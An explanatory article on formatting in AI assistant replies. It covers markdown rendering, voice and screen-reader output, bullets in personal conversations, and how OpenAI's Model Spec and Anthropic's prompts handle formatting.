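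The largest disagreement between readers and listeners in the set was over a request for an interesting fact about fish. One answer gave three facts with some elaboration, and the other gave one. Readers scored the three-fact answer 82.2 and the one-fact answer 47.8, while listeners scored them 58.2 and 90.7. One reader complained that the shorter answer "only gave one", while a listener thought the longer answer had gone off course because the user wanted one fact. This disagreement reflects length more than markup, and because it is an extreme case, it doesn't show how a typical answer fares.

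Two other large disagreements between readers and listeners fit the idea that listeners can't skip or check what they hear. In one, an answer gave a sensible film recommendation, then invented more of the conversation. Readers scored it 68.4 against 66.4 for the rival answer, and one called the ending "extra junk". Listeners had to hear the ending in full, as they would have to hear spoken asterisks, and they scored the answer 33.7 against 75.2. In the other, a user wanted a six-month wrestling storyline, and one answer crowned its champion after three months and broke off early. Readers marked it down to 44.9, but listeners scored it 90.1 and praised the story. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners missed the mistake because a storyline is hard to check by ear.

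The study provides little direct evidence about the effect of symbols. The researchers reviewed every recording and replaced those with glitches or mispronunciations, so they probably removed many that markup had spoiled. All of the answers also came from models writing for a screen. Length might have a different effect in answers written for speech, because the extra words would be easier to follow.

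Hearing the answer, rather than speaking to the assistant, seems to make people want less detail. In *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025), 484 people asked questions aloud but read the answers on a screen. Among 100 of the reasons they gave for their choices, the most common was the level of detail, at 31%, and people generally wanted more of it. The two studies used different questions and models, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, developers shouldn't shorten every answer just because the user is speaking, since a user who reads the answer on a screen may want the details.

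### Scoring a spoken turn

In EVA-Bench, Bogavelli and colleagues tried to score directly whether a particular answer is short enough, which developers can't learn from comparing pairs of answers. A simulated caller phones a voice agent about, for instance, rebooking a flight. A language model, GPT-5.2, then reads a transcript of the call and rates each of the agent's turns from 1 to 3. A 3 means a listener could comfortably take in the turn at one hearing, a 2 means it has one minor fault but is still manageable, and a 1 means it would overload the listener.

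The judge looks for four faults:

- filler or repetition within a turn
- too many facts, numbers, options or requests at once
- reading out a long list instead of summarizing it
- more background than the situation calls for

The instructions describe two to four sentences as typical, but the judge isn't supposed to just count words. An agent can spell out a booking code letter by letter ("B as in Bravo") without losing marks, because the caller needs to write it down. The last turn of a call can be a little longer to recap what will happen next.

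The program scores a call by converting each turn's rating of 3, 2 or 1 to 1, 0.5 or 0 and averaging the results. A call passes if it scores at least 0.5, so an agent with one turn at each rating would just pass, even though one of the three turns overloaded the caller. The threshold is deliberately lenient, and fewer than 1% of calls fell below it. Average scores for the 12 systems tested were closer to 0.8, ranging from 0.69 to 0.84, and cascades had both the lowest and the highest.

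By these rules, the three-sentence kettle answer would probably do well, but the longer version with the table read out in full would probably lose marks for having too many figures.

The judge agreed with human linguists about as well as they agreed with each other (0.82 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). The linguists were following the same instructions as the judge, so this agreement shows that people and the model apply the rules in the same way. It doesn't show that callers remember more from turns with high scores. Testing that would require asking callers afterwards what the agent had told them.

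The conciseness rules also don't cover markup. EVA-Bench has a separate measure, called speakability, for whether an agent's text suits a speech engine, but it doesn't count towards the main scores. A developer who looked only at conciseness could miss that an agent's brief answers were full of asterisks.

### Screen readers

Blind people and others who can't easily see a screen often use a screen reader, software that speaks what is on the display or sends it to a Braille device. It would usually be a mistake to write a long answer for a screen reader in the same plain sentences as for a voice assistant, even though both use a synthetic voice.

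A screen reader gives its user more control than a voice assistant does. The user can pause, go back a line, speed up the voice, or jump to the next heading or list. Jumping depends on formatting that the software can recognize. When a chat window renders the kettle answer as proper HTML, the screen reader can announce "Descaling a kettle" as a heading and tell the user that a list of three items follows. A voice assistant's user hears nothing about this structure unless the model puts it into words.

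The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for accessible websites, make it a basic requirement that any structure a page shows visually can also be detected by software or is stated in the text. In the winter of 2023–24, WebAIM, an accessibility organization at Utah State University, asked screen-reader users how they look for information on a long web page. About seven in ten said they start by moving through the headings. The respondents were volunteers and the question was about web pages, so the figure doesn't show how useful headings are in a chatbot's answer, though a six-section report would be tedious to search without them.

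When an answer is read aloud, a proper heading is more useful than text that only looks like one. Models often introduce a section with a short bold phrase on its own line. This works well enough on a screen, but a renderer treats the phrase as an ordinary paragraph, so a screen reader won't include it when the user jumps between headings. Most screen readers also don't announce bold in their usual settings, so the user would hear the kettle answer's warning about rinsing without any emphasis. This is another reason to make the warning step 4.

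Tables can work well too, if the application renders them as real tables. Screen reader users can then move from cell to cell and hear which column each figure belongs to. Some messaging converters put the table in a code block instead, which only helps people who can see the columns. Screen reader users hear a run of words, figures and vertical bars. A labelled list works better for them because it keeps each item next to its figure, such as "vinegar" next to "500 ml".

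When an interface doesn't render Markdown, screen-reader users have no headings or lists to jump between, and the software may read the symbols aloud, turning `**fill**` into "star star fill star star". Users can reduce how much punctuation they hear, but this affects everything else they read, including text where an asterisk or a number sign matters.

Cho and colleagues mention that better spoken answers could help people who can't read because of blindness or illiteracy. That is a good reason to improve voice assistants, but not a reason for a chat app to send plain text to everyone who uses a synthetic voice. Blind users skim web chats using headings and lists, so a developer who removed them to make a chat more accessible would take away that ability.

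## Formatting in casual and personal conversation

Headings and bullets can be wrong for a conversation even when the chat window renders them correctly. The risk is greatest when the user hasn't asked for anything like a document, such as when they make small talk, ask a one-line question or share bad news. Requests for advice are harder to judge because a list suits some of them.

### What a list suggests about the exchange

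People write differently in a report to a manager than in a text to a friend, and linguists call this variation by situation "register". Headings and bullets are common in reports, manuals and slides but rare in messages between friends, so they make a reply look like a document even when its wording is warm.

Even punctuation can affect how a message comes across. Psychologists at Binghamton University gave 126 students short exchanges in which someone answered an invitation with one word, such as "Sure". When the exchange looked like a text message, the students judged the answer less sincere if it ended with a full stop, but the full stop made no difference when the exchange looked like a handwritten note. The experiment shows that readers' expectations depend on the medium, though it didn't include bullets.

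Formatting also affects when the user gets to speak. In 1974, the sociologists Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson described how speakers build a turn out of units such as phrases or sentences, and how someone else may come in at the end of each one. A chatbot's user can't easily come in partway through a reply. If the reply contains six suggestions, the user usually gets all six before they can say that the first has already failed. A list makes it easy to keep adding suggestions because each item doesn't have to follow from the one before.

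### Two replies to bad news

Suppose someone writes:

> Didn't get the job. Three interviews, then a two-line email. I'd already told my mum I thought I had it. I feel like an idiot.

An assistant could answer with bullets under headings:

> **Dealing with job rejection**
>
> - Your disappointment is completely valid.
> - Rejection isn't a reflection of your worth.
> - Your family will understand.
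>
> **Next steps**
>
> - Ask the employer for feedback.
> - Note which questions you found hard.
> - Apply for similar roles.

Or it could answer in prose:

> I'm sorry. That's a miserable way to find out after three interviews. You weren't an idiot to think you had it, because they don't keep calling people back unless they're seriously considering them. I imagine having told your mum makes it harder, since now you have to tell her this too. Have you spoken to her yet?

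The first reply sounds like a leaflet. Its heading treats something that just happened to this person as a general topic, and its reassurances would fit anyone who missed out on a job.

It also gives no reasons for claims such as "Rejection isn't a reflection of your worth." The prose version uses the word "because" to present the three interviews as evidence that the person had good grounds for hope. The bulleted explanation of limescale also left out this kind of connection, but here the connection is the part most likely to comfort someone.

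The prose is also easier to answer. It ends with a question about one thing, which the person can answer in a word or use to say more. The list has six points, and it isn't obvious which one to answer. Assistants can also overuse closing questions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update in March 2026 that reduced endings such as "If you want…".

Length doesn't explain the difference, since the prose has 58 words and the list has 37. But the replies differ in wording as well as layout, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of bullets alone. If the assistant put each sentence of the prose on its own bullet, the reply would look like talking points but would still be kind and give its reasons. The first reply would still sound like a leaflet without its bullets and headings. Most of the harm probably comes from the kind of writing that a list encourages.

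### People who want the bullets

Some people would prefer the list. Someone with another interview tomorrow may want the next steps and no sympathy, especially from software. Someone reading on a phone between meetings may want to find the useful part quickly. A person with attention difficulties may lose track of a paragraph but read six short lines easily.

Short paragraphs would meet some of these needs. If the prose reply had a line break before "I imagine", it would be easier to read on a narrow screen and would still sound like one person talking to another. But the break wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to skip straight to the practical advice.

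In votes from the French arena Compar:IA, bold text was most strongly linked to winning on requests for advice, which is also evidence against always answering personal questions in prose. But the link was weaker in longer conversations, and "advice" is a broad category that includes both people asking how to negotiate a salary and people who have just lost out on a job.

### Simulated users with individual tastes

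If people differ this much, an assistant has to learn what each of them likes. *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can learn this from conversation alone. The researchers created 50 fictional users, each with a detailed personality and preferences about conversation. Each user talked to five models, for ten sessions of five turns with each model. The models never saw the users' profiles.

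A fictional user's structure preference might be for short paragraphs by default and bullets only when rushed. Another user might want numbered steps for how-to questions, and a third might want fewer than five bullets when short of time, with paragraphs available afterwards. These descriptions are more realistic than a simple split between people who like lists and people who don't, because the right format for each user depends on the situation. Length preferences work similarly, with one type of user wanting short, punchy replies in casual chat but in-depth explanations when discussing a problem.

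After each turn, the simulated user scored the reply from 1 to 5 on up to seven qualities. Formatting is not one of them, so a model that gave bullets to a user who prefers paragraphs would lose marks only if the mismatch affected another score. The closest qualities are formality matching, which covers slang and emoji, and conversation length. In the scoring guide for length, the best answer to "Hey, what's up?" is "Hey, I'm good, how about you?", and an answer that offers help with any questions or tasks gets a 2.

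GPT-5 had the highest overall average, 3.94, but scored 3.49 for length, behind Claude Sonnet 4 at 3.95. Rahman and colleagues looked through GPT-5's replies and found that they were often long and comprehensive when the user wanted something brief.

The models' scores for suiting their users rose over the first three sessions, then fell as the conversations became noisier and more emotional. Over all ten sessions, GPT-5's trend was almost exactly flat, and the other four models declined slightly. Having each model update a short summary of the user's preferences after every turn raised GPT-5's average score by about 3% and Claude Sonnet 4's by about 2%, but didn't help the other three.

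All the users in LikeBench are simulated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the profiles, played the users and scored the replies. The researchers read conversations for five of the 50 profiles and found that the scores matched their own judgement. The benchmark can therefore show whether a model adapts to a written description of a user, but not how many real people prefer paragraphs or which of the two replies above would help someone who had just lost a job. The five models tested are also well behind those now in use.

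### Complaints about bullets

Some users complain about bullets. In *Excessive Bullet Point Formatting Issue in ChatGPT Responses*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Sam objected that ChatGPT put them into letters and other continuous writing, sometimes even when asked for paragraphs. Another user reported the same problem with emails drafted by GPT-5.2. A third, who used ChatGPT for brainstorming, said it gave more than ten bullets at a time, which was too much to digest.

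These are anecdotes from people who went to a forum to complain, so they don't show how common the problem is. The complaints about letters and emails are also about text the user will send to somebody else, where the conventions of a letter matter more than the tone of the chat. The people who were brainstorming seem to have disliked the length of the answers at least as much as the bullets, so equally long answers in paragraphs might have annoyed them just as much. One wrote that ChatGPT "tries to cover every possible angle".

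### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT on 5 May 2026. In its launch post, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), OpenAI promised less "verbosity and overformatting". It updated the model on 28 May and described the result as more natural in everyday conversation, "with fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes an update announcement that called the previous version "too bullet pilled".

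In an example from the Malay edition of the launch post, someone asks, in lower case, how to tell a coworker to "quit yapping all the time". The older GPT-5.3 Instant offers five things to say, each under its own numbered title, and then three things to avoid. OpenAI comments that this feels somewhat overbuilt for a casual question and may have more structure than the user needs. GPT-5.5 Instant's answer has 30.2% fewer words but still gives five suggested lines and three tips, all in bullets.

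The new answer is less formal mainly because it drops the titles. Keeping the bullets was reasonable because the user has to pick one of five lines, which would be harder to compare in a paragraph. A casual tone in the question therefore doesn't rule out a list.

By August, OpenAI was using GPT-5.5 Instant as its example of too much formatting. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) said the new model "avoids unnecessary formatting" and compared the two on a question about whether a cyclist could ride to the beach after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant answered "Probably yes," followed by three bullets on rain, wind and temperature and a paragraph of caveats. When the cyclist added a departure time of 5:30, it wrote about 165 words with six bullets. GPT-5.6 Sol answered the follow-up in 50 words of prose, telling the cyclist they would stay dry and should bring a windbreaker.

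OpenAI doesn't say whether the GPT-5.5 answers predate the 28 May update. If they don't, the update left plenty of bullets in answers to one-line questions. In either case, a company's chosen examples show what it is aiming for but not how often the model achieves it. The cycling answers also differ so much in length that a reader might prefer the shorter one regardless of format.

In October, OpenAI introduced Intelligent UI, which lets GPT-6 put charts, buttons and forms in a reply. *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that ChatGPT decides when to use them and keeps to text for more basic questions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI gives GPT-6 an Intelligent UI to dial up chatbot's interactive outputs* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model learned "when a simple text response is enough". The model now has to make that judgement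 about more options, some of which, such as a form for tracking job applications, would suit the rejected applicant even less than the bullets did.

GPT-6.2 Sol reached ordinary ChatGPT conversations on 23 November. Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) reports improvements in reading images, searching the web and following instructions, so the update may help people who ask for prose more than people who want it but don't ask.

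### Settings for format

Sam had asked OpenAI for an option that would always produce paragraphs. ChatGPT has had something close to it since December 2025. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that OpenAI added controls that let users choose more, less or the default amount of warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists.

OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* shows how the headers-and-lists control changes the answer to a request for job interview tips. The answer is a five-item checklist with more markdown and a three-sentence paragraph with less. The checklist includes details that the paragraph lacks, such as planning an outfit and a route, while the paragraph explains that researching the company helps the applicant say why the role fits. Both answers are sensible, so this is a good case for letting the user choose.

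The setting applies to the current chat and to new ones, which is a problem for anyone whose needs change between messages. Suppose the rejected applicant chooses less markdown and gets a better reply to the bad news. A month later, they have three job offers and want to compare salary, hours and travel time. A table would be the best answer, but they have told ChatGPT to use fewer tables. The emoji control is more flexible because its "less" option tells the model to use emoji sparingly in chatty replies and leave them out of informational ones, whereas the option for less markdown makes no such distinction.

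ChatGPT's newer visual elements, such as charts and buttons, have a separate and weaker control. Zon.it's *Come togliere grafici e pulsanti dalle risposte di ChatGPT con GPT-6* (2026) explains that the "Layout and visuals" setting lets users reduce these elements but not remove them completely. OpenAI documents the setting only for the ChatGPT website, so someone who wants plain replies on a phone may have to ask for them in the chat or in their custom instructions.

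Custom instructions can also include conditions. A user could write, "Use lists for steps and comparisons, but just talk to me when I'm telling you about my day." This matches how LikeBench describes its fictional users, and probably what most people want, more closely than a request for more or less formatting. The model still has to recognize which kind of message it has received. "Didn't get the job" could be the start of a conversation about how the person feels or a request for help with the next application, and the user may not have decided which.

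## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules say about formatting

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI has revised its document, the Model Spec, several times since the first draft in May 2024. The 2024 and 2025 versions have explicit rules about Markdown. Anthropic's document, which it calls a constitution, deals mostly with values and judgement.

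The rules in the Model Spec describe the behavior OpenAI is aiming for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company usually writes the spec for zero to three months ahead, and that its released models don't fully follow it. Training can lag behind a new version or produce behavior that the spec doesn't call for.

### The "interactive" setting of 2024

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) proposed a setting called `interactive`, which an application could attach to its instructions. If the setting was true, the default, the model was to use Markdown, write in a chatty style and ask clarifying questions. If it was false, the model was to return only the requested content, with minimal formatting. The application, not the model, chose the value. OpenAI was still building support for the setting when it published the draft.

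The *Model Spec* draft illustrates the setting with a developer who asks for a basic HTML form with fields for a name, a guild and a comment. The developer adds that the model should respond with only the form, not the full HTML file. OpenAI compares two answers that contain the same form. One is bare code:

```html
<form action="/submit-comment" method="post">
    ...
</form>
```

The other begins with "Sure!" and puts the code between Markdown's code fences.

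When `interactive` is false, the bare code is right, because a program may insert the answer straight into a file. If it inserted the other answer, visitors to the web page would see "Sure!" and a row of backticks above the form. When `interactive` is true, OpenAI judges the fenced answer good and the bare one bad. The draft doesn't explain why, but one good reason is that markdown allows HTML, so a chat window may treat unfenced tags as part of the page. A user who wanted code to copy could then get a working form or a blank space.

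The setting also controlled what the model wrote around its answer. In another example, a developer with `interactive` set to false wants Python code translated into JavaScript. If the model asked where the JavaScript will run, which would be a reasonable question, the developer's program might save the question as if it were code. OpenAI's preferred answer instead assumes Node.js, a common environment, and states the assumption in a code comment, which the computer ignores.

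Leaving out everything except the requested content has a cost, which shows in an example about a function with a bug. The developer asks the model to add type labels to the function. With `interactive` set to false, the model should add the labels and leave the bug alone without mentioning it. In a chat, it should warn the user. (OpenAI's sample warning gets the bug backwards. It says the function never returns a negative number, when in fact it never returns a positive one.)

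The weakness of the setting is that it used one switch for two facts. Whether a person is taking part in the conversation is a separate matter from whether the display renders Markdown, and all four combinations exist:

| | A person is replying | Nobody is replying |
|---|---|---|
| **Markdown renders** | Chat window | Project notes saved on GitHub |
| **Markdown doesn't render** | Text message, phone line | JSON sent to another program |

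The true setting suits a chat window, and false suits JSON output. A chatbot that works by text message needs the clarifying questions that come with true and the minimal formatting that comes with false. Neither setting provides both, but the draft let developers get this combination by overriding any part of the setting with an instruction.

### Markdown "unless otherwise specified"

The February 2025 version instead made Markdown with LaTeX the default. OpenAI (2025) kept this rule in the October version. By then the `interactive` setting was gone, and the only setting still listed was a limit on answer length.

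The October rule allows headings, bold, italics, strikethrough, tables and code. A fenced code block must name its programming language after the opening backticks. To display a literal asterisk or backtick, the model should put a backslash before it, so the dimensions of a box measuring 20 by 15 by 10 cm would be written `20\*15\*10`. A renderer removes the backslashes, and the reader sees `20*15*10`. In a plain text field, the reader sees the backslashes too.

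OpenAI's example for the rule is a user who asks for the derivative of x². The approved answer is a sentence followed by a formula on its own line, which the model types like this:

```text
\[ \frac{d}{dx} x^2 = 2x \]
```

A display that supports LaTeX shows a neat equation. Other displays show 27 characters of notation when "2x" would have answered the question. Both versions are mathematically correct, and the question doesn't indicate which one the reader will be able to use.

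In the October text, OpenAI acknowledges that a model used through the API can't know whether there is an end user apart from the developer, or how its messages relate to what that person sees. OpenAI describes some developers whose software processes the output and typically needs a precise format, and others who build an interface for people.

Without the setting, the model has to infer from the request whether a program will read the answer. In the HTML example, the best clue is the instruction to respond with only the form. A model could read this as ruling out "Sure!" and the code fences, or only as ruling out the rest of the web page. In 2024, the setting would have resolved the ambiguity. Under the 2025 rule, a developer who wants bare code is better off asking for it explicitly.

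OpenAI says it will tell the model when a developer has changed the maximum length, so that the model can split a long file into parts instead of stopping mid-line. It also tells the model when the conversation is by voice. The October version does not describe telling the model whether a text display renders Markdown.

### How much formatting is "judicious"

OpenAI allows Markdown but asks the model to use formatting "judiciously", a word that appears in both the February 2025 and October versions. The October version puts it in a section called "Be clear and direct", which says formatting should help the user scan the response. The same section says the model should answer a question directly instead of listing facts. If a user asks for the capital of France, the model should name Paris, and OpenAI marks down an answer that names Paris only after two sentences about France.

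Neither of the section's two example questions is about formatting, though, so the section doesn't show how much formatting is judicious. Someone could use the rule either to defend the bold in the kettle answer as an aid to scanning or to object to it as clutter.

Examples elsewhere in the document are more informative, because OpenAI says they are also meant to show the desired style. In one from October 2025, a user who has been drawing for a while says they are still bad at faces. The approved reply starts by agreeing that faces are hard, then suggests practising one feature at a time, learning basic proportions and working from reference pictures. It uses ordinary paragraphs and explains what each exercise is for, though the three suggestions could easily have been bullets with bold labels. A reply to someone grieving for a parent also uses prose to suggest a support group, therapy and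 several personal projects.

OpenAI's 2024 draft uses a list in one emotional conversation, a reply to a user who says they might kill themselves. After a paragraph of sympathy, the reply gives two bullets, one with a crisis number to call and one with a number to text. The list is useful here because the person may need to find a number quickly, and it leaves the sympathetic paragraph intact.

### Who can change the default

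The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions at five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules come only from the Model Spec, and nobody can override them. System rules come from OpenAI. The rule on Markdown, the request for judicious formatting and the rules about the length of spoken answers are all guidelines.

Developers and users can override a guideline without mentioning it. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Similarly, if a developer writes, "Your replies go out as text messages," that should be enough for the model to drop the asterisks from the kettle answer, even though it doesn't mention Markdown. Defaults at the user level, where OpenAI puts truthfulness and objectivity, are harder to change because a model should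 depart from them only when someone explicitly asks.

The ranking also settles some conflicts. Suppose a developer specifies that the app shows only plain text, and a user asks for a table comparing three kettles. The developer has more authority, so the model should give the comparison in sentences or labelled lines. If the developer hasn't specified a format, the model can provide the table.

When two instructions from the same person conflict, the later one takes precedence. A user who writes "no bullets, please" and then asks for a bulleted list of the descaling steps should get the list. It is less clear whether the answer after that should use bullets. OpenAI says that a later instruction replaces an earlier one that it contradicts, but also that the model should lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant. The sensible reading is that the user made one exception and still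 doesn't want bullets in general, though continuing to use them would be defensible.

A weak default is probably right for formatting. If the Markdown rule were as strong as the rule on objectivity, a developer who mentioned text messages but forgot to ban Markdown would keep getting asterisks. The drawback is that a model may miss an implicit instruction, and two models may interpret the same one differently.

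### The rules for speech

The October 2025 version covers two voice modes in ChatGPT: "Standard", which chains speech-to-text, a text model and text-to-speech, and "Advanced", which uses a single speech-to-speech model. A system message indicates which mode is in use. The guidelines on what to say apply to both.

Under OpenAI's rules, a spoken answer should by default be conversational and a reasonable length for speech. If the model has a long list of suggestions, it should give a short overview and ask whether the user wants more. In OpenAI's example, a user asks what to consider when planning a 30th birthday party. The rejected answer has seven bullets with bold labels. The approved answer mentions the venue, guest list, food and drinks, and decorations in one sentence, then asks whether the user would like a detailed list or has something specific to start with.

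OpenAI says the seven bullets overload the user with detail. Listeners in Cho and colleagues' study similarly complained about length. The answer OpenAI approves is 47 words long, and the synthetic voice in the earlier kettle example would take about 18 seconds to read it aloud.

The 18-second answer isn't very useful, however, because most people planning a party have already thought of food and guests, so the user has to take another turn before learning anything. The model could have included some advice in an answer just as short, for instance that the user should settle the number of guests before booking a venue. If the user then asks for the detailed list, the model still has seven items to read out, unless it spreads them over several turns, as Cho and colleagues' prompt did with long procedures.

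Spoken answers can be long when the question calls for it. Another user asks for a detailed explanation of the causes of the First World War, and OpenAI rejects a single paragraph as too brief. The approved answer has about 180 words and would take over a minute to say aloud. It has no headings or bullets, but phrases such as "Nationalism is a good place to start" mark where each part begins. It also explains how alliances could turn a small dispute into a large war, which a list of causes might well have left out.

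None of the voice guidelines mentions Markdown, so the model has to infer that voice mode is an exception to the Markdown default. The inference is easy, and every approved spoken answer is free of markup, but a direct ban would have been safer for Standard voice, where separate software reads the text aloud.

### The 2026 revisions

OpenAI updated the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026. OpenAI said the changes covered relationships with teenage users, questions based on false premises, and the model's capabilities and limits, along with a few small edits. None of the changes it named was about Markdown or voice, so the October 2025 rules probably still applied after the update.

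On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its rules organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and care. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies the company's announcements, records that this version "retires most detailed style guidance". The announcement doesn't list the retired rules. The Markdown default, the word "judiciously" and the birthday-party example were all part of the detailed style guidance, so they may no longer apply and need checking against the new text before anyone quotes them as current policy.

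Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports OpenAI's reason for the change. The company now thinks that the style of an answer should adapt to the user's preferences, as shown by their feedback and context, because preferences vary by language, culture and individual. Some firmer standards remain, such as treating questions objectively.

This makes sense for users' formatting preferences, since no single rule could have satisfied all the fictional users in LikeBench. It is less convincing as a reason to drop rules about rendering, because a user may like tables whether or not the display can show them.

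In March 2026, OpenAI gave two practical reasons for keeping specific rules. Some rules compensated for models that couldn't work out the right behaviour from general principles, a need OpenAI said was shrinking. Others compensated for missing information, because a model rarely has information about what will happen to its answer. Whether markdown will be rendered is an example of this missing information. A more capable model will be better at picking up hints about the display, but if the request contains none, it can't determine how its answer will be displayed any better than a weaker model could.

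The loss of the detailed rules may matter less to developers than to people who want to predict what ChatGPT will do. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the new version with the old one and found that the ranking of instructions was fundamentally unchanged and that guidelines were still weak defaults that context can override. A developer who asks for plain text should therefore still get it. The blogger's complaint was about other sections OpenAI had removed as style guidance, such as those asking the model to love humanity and be curious, which the blogger did not consider matters of style.

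OpenAI also says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### Anthropic's constitution and an extracted document

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. The constitution leaves the format of an answer largely to Claude's judgement, so Claude can format a text message differently from a report, but developers have little basis for predicting whether a particular answer will contain asterisks.

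An earlier Anthropic document was reportedly more specific. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text that seemed to come from its training, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had trained Claude on a real document of this kind. The extracted text reportedly told Claude to use Markdown only if it was likely to be rendered, which is a clear alternative to OpenAI's 2025 rule. A model can make errors when reproducing its training text, so the extracted wording is weaker evidence than a document Anthropic published itself.

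### When the model doesn't know the display

The two rules agree whenever it is known where the model's answer will appear. They differ when an API request contains only a question. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, the model should use Markdown because nothing has specified otherwise, while under the extracted document's rule, it should estimate whether Markdown will render.

| What the display does | Markdown unless told otherwise | Markdown only if it will probably render |
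|---|---|---|
| Renders Markdown | Works | Works if the model guesses right, otherwise the formatting is missing |
| Shows raw text | Stray symbols | Works if the model guesses right, otherwise stray symbols |

Which rule does better depends on how often the display renders Markdown and how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that the display renders it, *r* the harm done by raw symbols, and *m* the harm done by missing formatting. Markdown is the better bet when

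$$p\,m > (1-p)\,r, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{r}{r+m}.$$

If showing raw Markdown symbols is as bad as leaving out formatting that would have rendered, the model should use Markdown whenever the display is more likely than not to render it. If raw symbols are three times as bad, it should use Markdown only when the chance of rendering is above 75%. These ratios are hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. Votes from chatbot arenas can't be used to measure it, because those voters saw rendered formatting.

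The harm from unrendered formatting also varies a lot by type. Raw bold markers barely affect the kettle answer, but raw LaTeX makes the limescale formula hard to read. The model should therefore be much surer that the display will render LaTeX before using it than it needs to be for bold. OpenAI's 2025 rule gives both the same default, which is hard to justify by this reasoning.

A fixed default fails the same way every time, an advantage the formula omits. A developer whose app can't render Markdown will see asterisks in the first test and can ban them or add a converter. A model that guesses whether Markdown will render may send plain text during testing and a table the following week. The engineer on OpenAI's forum pointed out that missing formatting is also harder to repair than stray symbols.

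This is a good argument when it applies to developers who test their apps and can change them. It doesn't help users of an app its developer has neglected, who see the stray symbols in every answer and have no system prompt to edit.

OpenAI's practice has been less consistent than its rule. The Model Spec made Markdown the default in February 2025 and still did in October, but GPT-5, released in August, defaulted to plain text in the API in case an application couldn't render Markdown. This caution is much closer to the reasoning in the document Weiss extracted. OpenAI's models may have departed from the Model Spec, or the company may have treated the API as a case where another format had been specified. Either way, a developer who relied on the published default would have expected Markdown and got plain text.

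When the display is unknown, the model can often use structure that is readable whether or not markdown renders. Without its markup characters, the kettle answer still has a title on its own line, three numbered steps and a separate warning. Removing the characters keeps stray symbols off displays that don't render markdown, and readers whose displays do render it lose only a large heading and some bold. This doesn't work for a long comparison or a page of mathematics, which are harder to read in plain text. For those, the model needs information about what the display can show, which the developer could provide in one sentence.

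## How developers tell a model which format to use

If the developer leaves that sentence out, the model has to guess the display from the rest of the request, usually the system prompt, the way the user writes, and the task.

A system prompt can indicate the display without mentioning formatting, for instance by calling the assistant a phone agent. In its 2025 prompts for Claude's own apps, Anthropic told Claude that people could reach it through a web, mobile or desktop chat interface, and that the person could see everything it wrote. Anthropic included the first statement so that Claude could answer questions about Anthropic's products, but Claude can also infer from it that it is writing for a chat window.

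The user's own writing is weaker evidence. Someone who types "how do i descale a kettle" in lower case probably wants a short, informal answer, and the 2025 prompts had Claude follow the user's style on emoji, using them only if the user had asked for them or had just used one. But a casual style is little help in guessing whether Markdown will render, because people write casually both in chat windows that render it and in text messages that don't.

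The task can be a better clue. A request for JSON suggests that a program will read the answer, and a request for a cover letter suggests that the user will paste it somewhere else.

The model can't check any of these guesses, and a wrong one can waste effort. *Claude Fable 5.1へのプロンプト*, the Japanese edition of Anthropic's guide to prompting Fable 5.1, describes apps in which the model runs commands on a computer but the screen hides most of their output. Unless the developer mentions this, the model may run a command just to "show" the user a result that never appears. Anthropic recommends adding a short note after each hidden output, stating that only the model can see it and that anything the user needs must go in the reply.

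### Why the prompt in Claude's apps doesn't reach developers

A developer's program sends its own text through the API, so the request never includes the Claude app's system prompt. This is sensible, since much of that prompt would be wrong elsewhere. For example, the June 2026 prompt, reproduced in English on Anthropic's Russian page *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), has Claude point unhappy users to a thumbs-down button, which someone texting a company would not have.

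Anthropic publishes the formatting rules it uses on the Claude website, so developers who prefer that formatting can copy the rules into their own prompts. But the rules were written for a chat window, so the developer of a text-message service would still need to tell the model that the display shows raw text.

Claude also receives instructions outside the published prompt. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Cowork, its agents for programming and office work. When he asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published prompt, its reply described blocks of instructions, on things like memory, web search and creating files, that the app adds when those features are on. Some of those blocks could affect formatting.

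### Claude's formatting rules from 2025 to June 2026

In its autumn 2025 prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic already asked for much less formatting than people tend to associate with chatbots. It ruled out lists in casual, empathetic or advice-driven conversations unless the user specifically asked for one. Claude was to write reports, documents and explanations in prose, without bullets or numbered lists and with little bold, and to list things within a sentence. If it did use bullets, they had to follow CommonMark, and each had to be at least a sentence or two long.

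By April 2026, Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.7 told Claude never to use bullets when it had decided not to help, because the extra care could "help soften the blow". Bullets can make a refusal look like a list of violations, while writing in prose requires Claude to explain its decision. Anthropic cites no test of whether people take a refusal better in prose.

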